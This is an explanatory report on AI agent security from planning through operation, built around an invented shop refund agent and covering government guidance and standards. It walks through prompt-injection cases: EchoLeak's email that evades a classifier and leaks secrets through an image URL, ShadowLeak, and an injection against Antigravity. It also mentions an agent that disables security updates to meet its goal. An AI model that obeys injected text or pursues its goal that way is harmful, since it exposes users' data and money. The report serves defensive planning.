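# Security across the life of an AI agent, from planning to operation, and why testing before release is often missing

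## What an AI agent is and the stages of its life

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and acts through tools, with limited human direction. The language model, like the one behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces a likely continuation. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as a database query, an email sender or a payment interface. A chatbot's mistake is usually just a wrong sentence on the screen. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) that the same mistake by an agent using tools in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or move money.

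Three parties usually share the work of building and running an agent. The model developer trains the language model. The agent builder, which may be a vendor or an in-house team, connects the model to instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The deploying organisation runs the agent on its own systems and data. Any of them can introduce a vulnerability, and they may make their decisions months apart, so an agent's security is hard to judge from the finished product alone.

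### One request, followed through the parts

In an invented example, an online shop selling kitchen goods has an agent that answers customer-support email and can issue refunds. A model developer supplies the model over the internet. The instructions are a page of standing text from the agent builder ("refund damaged goods up to £50; pass anything larger to a person"). The tools look up orders, pay refunds and send email. The memory holds notes on earlier conversations. The credentials are secret keys or tokens, which the agent presents to the order database and the payment service to show that it is allowed to use them.

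A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. A controlling program combines the instructions, the notes from memory and the email into one long text, the prompt, and passes it to the model. The model returns text that amounts to a request to look up order 4417. The controlling program looks up the order with the agent's credential and adds the result (kettle, £38, delivered Tuesday) to the prompt. The model runs again on the longer prompt and produces a request to refund £38. The payment service checks the credential, finds it valid and issues the refund. The model then runs once more and writes a polite reply to the customer and a note for memory.

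The model only wrote text that another program acted on; it never contacted the payment service itself. The payment service checked the agent's credential without dealing with the customer, and that credential would have been just as valid for a different order.

*Trustworthy agents* (April 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent slightly differently, into the model, its tools, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, and the environment in which everything runs. The practical point is the same under either division. Anthropic warns that an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model if the harness is badly configured, a tool permits too much or the environment is exposed.

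### Text that acts as a command

Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Any email in the inbox that the shop's agent reads could carry an indirect injection, since strangers wrote all of them.

Prompt injection works because the controlling program puts the developer's instructions and outside text into the same prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The prompt contains both the developer's instruction and the candidate's CV. If the CV contains a hidden line telling the system to approve the candidate, the model may treat that line as an instruction too.

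This resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking which part of a query is data, which the database engine will then never execute. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent, because they only process a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predict the next one. Developers can filter for suspicious text, train models to give priority to genuine instructions, or put markers around outside material. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't create a boundary that always holds. He concludes only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", and his argument concerns models as they now work, so it isn't a proof about every future design. For someone planning an agent today, the safe assumption is that some injections will get through.

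### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product that answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' account of the attack.

The attack starts with one email from outside the company. The email addresses its human recipient and never mentions an AI, so Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts doesn't flag it. It also touches on enough everyday office topics that Copilot is likely to retrieve it when the employee later asks an ordinary question. The attacker's instructions are then in the same prompt as the company's internal material. They direct the model to find the most sensitive item it can and put it in the web address of an image. The browser loads the image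 automatically, which sends the secret to the attacker's server through a Microsoft service that the page already trusts.

The attack was new because it worked without the employee clicking anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot that also began with a phishing email and collected data from the inbox, but it needed the user to click a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind that earlier attack in July 2024.

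Aim's researchers reported EchoLeak in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*; publication followed on 11 June. Microsoft calls it "AI command injection" in the vulnerability record that GCVE (2025) reproduces. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. The scores differ because Microsoft counted the damage as spreading beyond the vulnerable component and allowed for slight tampering with data, while the database did neither.

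Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's advisory found no exploitation and required no action from customers, because Microsoft made the repair on its side. The discoverers, who sell protection against this kind of attack, gave accounts that don't quite agree. Ravia wrote that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented it. Aim Security's question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, mentions that customers could configure Copilot to ignore external email. Most likely, the default settings left customers exposed, and a safer setting existed but would have made Copilot less useful.

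In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot was barely an agent. It read content and displayed an answer, without using tools to make payments or change records. But it had the combination that Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) analyzes EchoLeak in a similar way and finds a related combination in ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data left from the provider's servers, so the victim's own security software might have recorded nothing. One patch did not end Copilot's problems, as STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists a later flaw with the same "AI command injection" label, though this one required some action by the user and scored 7.1.

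### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for the underlying fault long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run, at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler wrote over it and destroyed the billing data.

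The user had no right to alter that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. A confused deputy is a trusted program or agent that someone without the necessary rights has tricked into using its own. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. He proposed replacing the file name with a "capability", a single reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging output, and the compiler would not need to use its own authority there.

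The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler. The shop supplies the payment credential, strangers supply much of the text, and the payment service checks only the credential. David C argues that engineers could repair the compiler, but a language model is "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker who controls the text can use the agent's tools directly.

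Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Blast radius is the most damage an agent could do if it made a mistake or an attacker took it over. If the shop's payment credential works for any order and any amount, the blast radius is every refund the payment service would still pay. A £50 limit in the agent's instructions doesn't reduce it, because the instructions are just more text in the prompt. Suppose instead that the payment service itself accepts only orders belonging to the customer whose email is open, pays only to the original card and refunds no more than £50 per order. Even a perfect injection would then get the attacker at most £50 on each of their own orders.

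David C relays a simple rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Ravia similarly argues that in EchoLeak, an outsider's email should never have been able to reach insiders' data. Applied strictly to Copilot, the rule would cut off internal files whenever an outside email entered the prompt, but much of an office assistant's value comes from combining the two.

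### Same input, different action

Unlike a till, an AI agent may respond differently to the same input. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint government guidance of May 2026, attributes this to randomness in models and changes in the surrounding context. So one harmless response to a malicious email is weak evidence that the agent will resist the same email next time. If an attack works one time in twenty, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends twenty emails has about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

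Behaviour can also change when nobody at the shop has touched the code. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, notes that a change to a prompt, model or interface can alter behaviour that developers had already accepted. The model developer might replace the model with a newer version that obeys text in attachments more readily. Or the courier might add a free-text comment field to its tracking data, which would let another group of strangers write into the agent's prompt. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem, since the libraries it uses also change. Hardy's compiler code, for example, was correct until someone gave the compiler an extra permission.

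Chen and colleagues distinguish between when a failure becomes visible and when its cause was introduced. For example, a wrongful refund shows up during operation, but its cause may be a permission someone granted during planning or a model change nobody tested.

### The five stages

The stages of an AI agent's life are plan, build, test, deploy and operate, with retirement as the end of operation. The decision that closes each stage separates it from the next, since teams write code and try things out throughout.

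| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Decision that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A task someone wants done, and the systems and data it touches | A list of permitted actions, and a threat model: a written account of who might attack, by what route and with what result | Should an agent do this task at all, and with how much access? |
| Build | The plan, a model, tools and outside components | The complete agent, with its instructions, credentials and limits, as one numbered version | Does this version match the plan, and is it complete enough to test? |
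| Test | That version, with its real tools and permissions, in a sandbox: an isolated environment with technically enforced limits | A record of which attacks worked, how often, and what the builder repaired | The release gate: a named person may stop the release if stated conditions are unmet |
| Deploy | The released version and any conditions on its release | An agent at work on live systems, under graduated autonomy: access widens in steps, each depending on evidence from the last | Does the evidence justify the full access that the plan allows? |
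| Operate | The agent in service, its logs, and changes to its model, tools or data | Repairs, incident reports, and new versions that go back to an earlier stage | When should the organisation retire the agent, revoke its credentials and dispose of its memory? |

For the shop, testing real tools in a sandbox means connecting the actual refund tool, with its actual limits, to a copy of the payment service that moves no money. The stages do not always run in order. A working agent goes back to testing when it gets a new model version, and back to planning if testing finds a serious enough problem.

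### How other schemes divide the lifecycle

Published schemes include similar stages but differ in where they place testing. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the American research organisation RAND, has four stages: design, develop, deploy and operate. It includes evaluation, red teaming (testing in which people or programs act as attackers) and safety testing in all four, and says such repetition is intentional. The joint government guidance has the same four stages but puts red teaming under "develop". Chen and colleagues divide an agent's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance, with no stage for testing. Ge and colleagues list testing separately in their five groups of activities: requirements; architecture and design; implementation and integration; testing and assurance; and maintenance and evolution. They report that LangChain, which makes software for building agents,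 also names testing as a step, while Microsoft's steps are discovery, experimentation, building, deployment and operation.

RAND's scheme also fits an agent builder awkwardly because it follows the making of a model. "Develop" runs from pretraining through fine-tuning to evaluation, and protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, is central to "deploy". A company that rents its model has no weights to protect. But RAND places decommissioning under design as well as operation, which suits agents because a credential that nobody listed during design is easy to leave active when the agent is retired.

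Giving testing its own stage makes it easier to notice when a team has skipped it. If testing belongs to every stage, a team can do a little in each and never try to attack the complete agent, without missing any particular decision. RAND's repetition of testing guards against the opposite mistake of treating one round of tests as permanent clearance. A team can combine the two approaches by making testing a separate stage that the agent must pass before release, and repeating that stage whenever the agent changes.

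The word "lifecycle" can also refer to the steps of a single run. *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a "lifecycle security architecture" with five stages: initialization, input, memory, decision and execution. They cover a run from loading the agent's components to carrying out an action, and the refund agent would pass through them while answering the email about the kettle. The paper's claim of "full-lifecycle coverage" therefore refers to protection while an agent runs. A product that makes the same claim in this sense may never have gone through a security test before release.

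## Who is responsible at each stage

An agent's model developer, its builder and the organisation that deploys it can each secure only the part they control. Suppose a shop buys a refund agent from the vendor that built it. The model developer can train the model to resist injected instructions, but it has never seen the refund tool. The vendor can put a £50 limit in the refund tool's code. The shop issues the payment credential, and if that credential works for every order, neither the model developer nor the vendor can restrict it.

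The business owner at the shop is the head of customer service, the manager who wants the task done and answers for the result. That person decides whether an agent should pay refunds at all and how much money the shop can afford to lose to mistakes. The engineers connect the agent to the shop's systems, issue its credentials and set limits in the payment service. The security team works out how an attacker might abuse the agent, tries those attacks and watches for them later. It can estimate how likely a bad refund is, but it can't judge whether faster customer service is worth the loss. The business owner can, but a manager with a launch date to meet shouldn't be the only one judging the test results.

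The Governance Institute of Australia also advises boards to treat deploying an agent as a decision to delegate, and to assign an owner to every agent, according to IDM's *Directors Cannot Rely On Automation as a Legal Defence*.

One company may hold several of these roles. If the shop's own engineers build the agent, the shop takes on the agent builder's duties as well as its own. It then has full access to the instructions and code, which makes testing easier. But the builder doesn't have to give a buyer test results, so people outside the project may not notice that there are none.

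### The joint government guidance

The main government document on these duties is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written for government, critical infrastructure and industry. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

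The guidance creates no legal duties. The agencies describe the material as general in nature and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. NSA (2026) calls it an information sheet and encourages organisations that use agents to adopt its measures. The agencies still advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The refund agent might count as low-risk if the payment service itself enforces strict limits, but hardly if the agent's credential covers any amount.

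The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege risks** arise when an agent has more access than it needs.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from insecure set-up, such as a system that checks a permission at start-up and never again.
- **Behaviour risks** include an agent reaching its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent with the goal of keeping a server running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
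- **Structural risks** come from the connections among agents, tools and outside components, through which one fault can spread.
- **Accountability risks** arise when nobody can work out which component or decision caused an action.

The agencies' example of a configuration risk resembles the shop's situation. An organisation has an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored earlier. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Three parties share responsibility. The component's maker had a weakness in its product, the agent's builder let it reuse old permission decisions, and the organisation skipped a proper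 review and failed to separate its agents. Any of them could have prevented or reduced the loss.

### Who has to test before release

Each part of the guidance opens with a note on its audience. The agencies seem to use "developers" to mean both model developers and agent builders, since the advice for them ranges from training methods to sandbox tests. "Operators" are organisations that deploy agents.

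| Part of the guidance | Most relevant to | Who else may want to consult it | Testing and related work in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing | Developers | Vendors and operators, when sourcing agents | None |
| Developing | Developers and vendors | Operators, when choosing agents | Evaluation, sandbox tests, red teaming |
| Deploying | Vendors and operators | Developers, to make sure their agents can support the controls | Threat modelling, tests of incident response, continuous evaluation |
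| Operating | Vendors and operators | Developers, for the same reason | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), red teaming, attempts to bypass safeguards |

The advice to test an agent in a sandbox before production is in a part that operators "may want to reference" when they choose a product. An operator that read only the two parts written mainly for operators would model the threats, rehearse its response to an incident and start the agent with little access. It would then evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to widen that access. The part on deploying has no advice to attack the complete agent before launch, and the operator would first read about penetration testing and red teaming in the part on operating.

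The problem is how the advice is arranged, and the agencies probably did not mean to excuse operators from testing. An organisation that builds its own agent is also a developer, so the advice on developing applies to it. An appendix also lists threat modelling, with measures suited to the agent's environment, among the steps to take before adopting an agent. Starting with little access limits the damage while the operator learns how the agent behaves, but a cautious launch exposes the agent only to the attacks that happen to arrive. If no customer tries an injection in the first month, the shop will not have learned whether one would work.

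The agencies also concede that current evaluation methods only partly capture real deployment conditions. This strengthens the case for a test by the operator, who knows those conditions best. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, in later advice on using agents for cyber defence, recommends that adopters carry out regular red teaming and adversarial testing. However, "regular" does not specify when the first test should happen.

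ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223, is more direct. It requires that system operators "shall conduct testing prior to the system being deployed", with support from developers. It only recommends hiring independent testers. A system operator is whoever is responsible for deploying a system within their own infrastructure, or a contractor who does this for someone else.

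ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, defines developers as those who create or adapt a model or system, so the term again covers both the model developer and the agent builder. It adds data custodians, who control data permissions and integrity. At the shop, the custodian might be the manager of the order database. The remaining roles are end-users and affected entities, and one organisation can hold more than one role.

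ETSI also requires developers to put a system through a security assessment before they release it, and says they should share the findings with operators. If developers can't resolve a threat, such as prompt injection, they must tell operators, who can then include it in their own threat models. Both developers and operators must limit the system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires, and re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

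These requirements bind only organisations that claim to meet the standard or have agreed to it in a contract. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, but adoption doesn't make it law. The standard covers AI systems in general and has no provisions specific to agents. It also doesn't specify which test results should block a deployment or who may refuse one. According to WiredGov, it builds partly on earlier guidelines from CISA and the British cyber security centre, so its origins overlap with those of the joint guidance.

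Australia's federal government makes the public body that uses an agent responsible for testing it. On 4 June, the government's adviser on digital services, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), announced new rules for agents, the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. Public bodies are "expected to apply" the addendum along with the older, general standard. The addendum's section on evaluation requires them to test an agent against unexpected inputs and evaluate how it interacts with its tools, memory and environment. The general standard, the *Australian Government AI technical standard*, covers systems built in-house and by outside providers, and the public body stays accountable for meeting it even when it buys the agent from a supplier.

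A team could still skip testing or finish it too early. The general standard serves only as guidance for early experiments and pilots, so a team might call its agent a pilot even while the agent works on real cases. The Digital Transformation Agency limits this by forbidding public bodies from going beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed the quality, governance and security of the data. The "evaluate" stage also comes before "integrate", so a team that followed the stages in strict order could finish testing before the agent had all its final connections.

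### What a vendor's test leaves out

Suppose the vendor tested its refund agent thoroughly by attacking it, using test accounts with invented customers and orders and a credential made for the test. The shop then connects the same product to its own payment service with a credential that covers every order at any amount. The vendor may have correctly found that an injection succeeds once in a hundred attempts, but it could not have found how much money one success would cost the shop, because that depends on a credential that did not exist yet.

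The vendor also doesn't know who can write to the shop's systems that the agent reads. Former suppliers, for instance, may still be able to edit the product catalogue. The vendor could simulate text injected by such sources if it knew of them, but it usually has no right to copy a customer's live records into its own test environment.

Customers also combine features differently. A product with ten optional connections has 1,024 possible combinations (2¹⁰), before counting the permissions each connection might carry. The vendor can test the common combinations, but it can't anticipate the customer's other agents. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation reviews a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent, and other agents later come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow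 can then change contracts and approve payments. A test of the procurement agent on the vendor's premises would have included neither the broad permissions the organisation gave it nor the agents that came to rely on it.

The Digital Transformation Agency's definition of an agent's environment reflects this difference. It includes the surrounding systems, data sources, integrations and trust boundaries, all of which belong to the customer. An agent would be a partial exception if it had a single fixed task and ran on the vendor's servers with permissions that no customer could change. The vendor's test could then cover most of what matters, though customers would still supply the data.

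The vendor's test remains useful because the customer can't easily repeat it. The vendor can see the full instructions, the code and the exact model version, and can find faults that affect every customer. With those results, the customer can concentrate on its own credentials, data and connections. It may still need the vendor's help to understand why an attack worked, which is a practical reason for ETSI to require developers to support the operator's test. A customer that wants this help should have it written into the contract.

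### Who does the work and who can stop it

The table below assigns every task to a party and names who may halt each stage, for a bought agent like the shop's. None of these documents does both, so the table combines their advice with the usual division of work inside a company.

| Stage | Model developer | Agent builder | Business owner | Engineers | Security team | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
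| Plan | Discloses known limits and unresolved threats | Lists the access the agent needs | Defines the task and the acceptable loss | List the systems and data involved | Leads the threat model | Business owner, by refusing or narrowing the task |
| Build | Supplies a tested model version | Writes the instructions and puts limits in the tools | Approves any change to the task | Create narrow credentials and enforce limits | Reviews permissions and outside components | Agent builder, by withholding the version; engineers, by withholding credentials |
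| Test | Shares its own test findings | Tests the product, shares findings and repairs faults | Agrees beforehand which results are acceptable | Set up a sandbox that matches the real systems | Attacks the complete agent or hires testers | The person named for the release gate |
| Deploy | Gives notice of model changes | Helps with set-up and repairs | Approves each widening of access | Start with narrow access and widen it in steps | Checks the evidence before each step | Business owner, by refusing wider access; engineers, by withdrawing access |
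| Operate | Reports new weaknesses and changes | Supplies repairs and new versions | Answers for the agent's actions | Keep logs and maintain the off switch | Monitors the agent and repeats attacks after changes | A named person on duty, by pausing the agent |

The business owner, engineers and security team all belong to the deploying organisation, so it does most of the security work even when it has built nothing. The model developer can stop the agent by withdrawing the model from every customer, but this is of little use from day to day because the developer cannot see whether, for example, a shop's agent is making mistakes with refunds.

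Whoever has the authority to stop the agent also needs a technical way to do it. If the shop can pause the agent only by calling the vendor, refunds will continue until someone answers. Engineers who control the payment credential can end the refunds at once by cancelling it. The Digital Transformation Agency's design advice includes minimum technical requirements for kill switches, which halt the agent, and a link from each switch to the organisation's operating controls.

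At the release gate, the problem is more often a lack of authority. The named person needs to be able to refuse a launch that the business owner wants, so a security team that can only advise is not enough. In a very small company, the owner may also have to be the gatekeeper, and should at least write down the conditions that would stop the launch before seeing the test results.

Australian public bodies have a formal version of the business owner. According to APS Academy, each use of AI covered by the government's policy must have an "accountable use case owner", whose name a senior official keeps on a register. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires owners of high-risk uses to be able to identify and manage the risks. Owners may delegate their tasks to other suitable staff. That is sensible for technical work, but if an owner also delegates the release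 decision, the person named on the register may never have looked at the evidence.

### How many organisations have settled accountability

The AI Security Decisions Report, a September 2026 survey of more than 300 security professionals by Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, suggests that many organisations have not decided who is accountable for AI security decisions. According to Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, the most common answer was that the chief information security officer (CISO) or central security leadership was primarily accountable, but this was the case at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said that several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said that their organisation had not yet established accountability, so about a quarter had no single person in charge.

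Respondents without established accountability were about twice as likely as those whose CISO was accountable to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. Zeltser takes this as a sign that many of these organisations have made no deliberate decision about AI security. That may be right, but the group without established accountability is only about 40 people, an eighth of just over 300, so a few different answers could change the ratio noticeably. Organisations new to AI might also lack both an owner and controls because they have little to protect yet.

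The survey has other limits. The respondents were security professionals who chose to answer, so organisations with no security staff are probably missing, and people who already follow Zeltser and Yu are probably over-represented. A security professional may also name the CISO where the head of customer service would name someone else. Zeltser and Yu have an interest in the subject because they created a framework that organisations can use to assign owners, described in *The AI Defense Matrix*. The survey also covered AI security decisions in general, so an organisation could name its CISO as accountable and still have nobody with the power to stop an agent's release.

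A separate survey of 113 CISOs in April and May 2026 had similar results. Security Today (2026) reports that 74% of the CISOs it classed as optimistic had clearly defined ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of those it classed as pessimistic. Clear ownership may have made the optimistic group safer or only more confident, and a survey of opinions can't show which.

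## Planning: deciding what the agent may do

Planners first decide whether a task needs an agent. If it does, they define the task, the data the agent will read and the actions it may take. They then decide which actions need a person's approval and what evidence they will require before release. At the kitchen shop, the head of customer service makes these decisions with the engineers and the security team before anyone connects a model to the payment service.

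### Whether the task needs an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to compare an agent with other ways of handling repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. Suppose the shop receives 200 support emails a day, and 120 ask where a parcel is. A tracking link in the dispatch email would remove most of those. Another 50 report damaged goods. For these, a web form could collect the order number and the fault, and a fixed program could refund anything that meets the shop's conditions. The program doesn't interpret free text, so an attacker couldn't manipulate it with instructions written in a message.

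The form fails when a customer has lost the order number or describes two problems at once, and a language model handles such emails much better. But the model doesn't have to act on what it reads. The *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, begins with a category called "No Agency", in which the system follows fixed steps and makes recommendations, and a person makes any changes. At the shop, the model would read each email and propose a refund for an employee to pay. If each payment takes the employee a minute, letting the model pay refunds itself would save another 50 minutes a day. The head of customer service can weigh that saving against the blast radius.

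### The task and its data

The Australian Government's addendum on agents requires public bodies to identify an agent's tasks, goals and success criteria, and to keep its scope narrow. "Resolve customer complaints" is too broad, because almost any action might resolve one. A usable version for the shop would be: "For items delivered in the last 30 days, find the order, decide whether the customer reports damage, and refund the item's price up to £50. Pass everything else to a person." With this version, a tester can tell whether the agent has done something wrong.

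The success measure needs the same care. If the shop counts only closed tickets, an agent that refunds everyone will score well. The shop should also count unjustified refunds and tickets that customers reopen.

For this task, the agent needs the open ticket and that customer's account and orders. It doesn't need other customers' records or full card numbers. For each source, the planners should record how sensitive it is and who can write to it. Anyone with an email address can write to a ticket. The shop's software creates the order record, but customers type the delivery instructions in it. The planners should also list the agent's memory as a source, because the model writes its notes after reading strangers' emails. An attacker could get an instruction into a note that then affects how the agent handles a later ticket.

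### The permission table

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Anyone can email the shop, so an attempted attack is about equally likely against every action. The table below therefore uses only impact and reversibility. The action classes come from Lenny Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix*, which separates reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting.

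| Action and class | Impact of a mistake | Can the shop undo it? | At launch | Most the plan allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the open ticket (read) | Low | Nothing to undo | Agent alone | Agent alone |
| Look up that customer's account and orders (read) | Medium: could expose an address | Not once the data has left the shop | Agent alone | Agent alone |
| Add a note to the ticket (write) | Low | Yes | Agent alone | Agent alone |
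| Reply to the customer (send) | Medium: a false promise or leaked data | No | A person approves | Agent alone, to the address on the account |
| Refund up to £50 to the original card (spend) | Low for one, high for many | Rarely | A person approves | Agent alone, within limits |
| Refund more than £50 (spend) | High | Rarely | Agent recommends, a person pays | Agent recommends, a person pays |
| Change a customer's email address (write) | High: an attacker could take over the account | Only partly | Unavailable to the agent | Unavailable to the agent |
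| Delete a ticket or account (delete) | High | Only from a backup | Unavailable to the agent | Unavailable to the agent |

Zeltser counts an action as a write if the agent could reverse it in the same system without a saved copy. Otherwise it counts as a delete, even if the organisation keeps backups, because a backup may be missing or out of date. Changing an email address is a write by this test, but restoring the old address wouldn't recover anything an attacker received in the meantime.

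If an agent can refund up to £50 at a time, the total it can pay out depends on how many refunds it can make. If the shop has 4,000 recent orders and the agent's credential works for all of them, the agent could pay out £200,000 without breaking the £50 limit. If the payment service only allows refunds to the customer on the ticket, and that customer has two recent orders, the agent could pay out at most £100.

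Some actions belong to more than one class. If the payment service emails a receipt after every refund, each refund both spends money and sends a message. Zeltser's rule is to apply the stricter of the two approval requirements.

### Which actions need approval

Zeltser would require a person's approval wherever the organisation can't undo a mistake faster than the damage spreads. If an agent reads untrusted text, as the shop's does, he would also have a person approve every kind of action where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. If such an agent must act alone, the organisation should tighten the limits on what the agent can do. The shop's plan requires approval at launch and relies on tight limits later.

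Under the joint government guidance, designers and operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an email containing injected instructions might trick it into treating a refund as routine and skipping approval.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes several ways approval could also fail. A button marked "Update customer record" might hide a direct change to a live database. A reviewer with too many requests may approve them all without reading. Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers within a time limit, so an attacker could submit one on Friday evening and wait. The shop's approval screen should therefore show the order, the amount, the customer's own words and any earlier refunds, and an unanswered request should expire without payment.

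### Building the threat model

The security team can start by drawing the path from an incoming email to a payment and marking every place where someone outside the team can add text. Next, it lists what the shop could lose, such as money, customers' data and reliable records, and who could cause each loss. It then traces each route to a tool, assuming the model follows the attacker's instructions. Finally, it writes down the limit that should stop the attack and the risk that would remain.

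Suppose someone knows that a particular customer bought a mixer. They email the shop from a forged address in that customer's name and ask which delivery address is on file. The agent finds the account and sends the impostor the customer's home address. This attack needs no injection, because the agent is doing its job for the wrong person. If the agent can reply only to the email address already on the account, the impostor receives nothing, but the shop would still be exposed to someone who had taken over the customer's mailbox.

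| Source of the threat | Route | Result if nothing stops it | Planned limit | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer with a real order | Hidden instruction in an email | Refunds on other people's orders | Payment service checks customer, order and amount | False refunds up to £50 on the customer's own orders |
| An impostor | Forged sender address | A customer's data leaks | Replies go only to the address on the account | An impostor who controls the real mailbox |
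| A courier's employee | Instruction in a delivery comment | A refund nobody asked for | The agent sees delivery codes, not comments | A false delivery code |
| Any sender | Text that the model copies into memory | Wrong decisions on later tickets | Separate notes for each customer | The sender's own later tickets |
| No attacker | Payment service responds late and the agent asks again | Two refunds for one kettle | Payment service refuses a repeat refund | Partial refunds, which staff must check |

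The last column matters most to the head of customer service, who has to accept those risks or narrow the task. Testers can also reproduce the attack or fault in each row later.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a quick check for data theft, a common threat. An agent is at risk if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. The shop's agent meets all three conditions, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak attack, because it looks up private data in accounts, reads emails from strangers, and sends replies.

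Removing any one of the three would stop this kind of theft, but it would also make the agent less useful. Without private data, the agent could explain the returns policy but not tell a customer whether their kettle qualified. Without untrusted content, customers would have to choose a fault from a list, and anyone with an unusual problem would wait for a person. Without a way to send data out, the agent could still look up orders and draft replies, but an employee would have to check and send each one. The shop gives up the least with this last option, and the plan requires it at launch.

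Willison found that vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves. An agent builder can easily overlook such a route, as with the automatically loaded image in EchoLeak. Willison also relays a demonstration in which the security company PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's programming tool, with instructions in tiny type on a web page. The tool's agent collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then sent them out by visiting a malicious site in its browser.

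Willison also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. The shop has another option because it controls its own tools. If the agent can read only the account linked to the ticket and reply only to the address on that account, a successful attempt to steal data would only send customers their own data. This depends on technical limits that the model can't change.

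The trifecta doesn't cover every threat, so the shop still needs the rest of its threat model. Even an agent with no private data and no outgoing mail could pay false refunds if it had the refund tool.

### What the threat frameworks add

A small team is likely to miss threats it hasn't seen before, and published frameworks can help it find them. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of web-security risks, released one such framework, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. Its entries include goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, and memory poisoning. OWASP links some of them to real cases, such as EchoLeak for goal hijacking.

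One entry, the exploitation of people's trust in agents, is missing from the shop's threat table. An injected email could make the model write a convincing case for a false refund and send it to the person who approves payments, so the approval screen needs to show the customer's own words as well as the agent's summary. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP also introduces "least agency", giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, limited task. The shop would apply least privilege when deciding whether its agent has the refund tool at all, and least agency when deciding whether the agent may use it without asking.

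MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, which helps a team think about an attack as a series of steps. Someone planning to defraud the shop might first send several harmless emails to learn how the agent replies, and the shop could watch for that. MAESTRO, which Nguyen and colleagues count among OWASP's documents, works through the system's architecture layer by layer, so the shop would examine the ticket software and the logs as well as the model.

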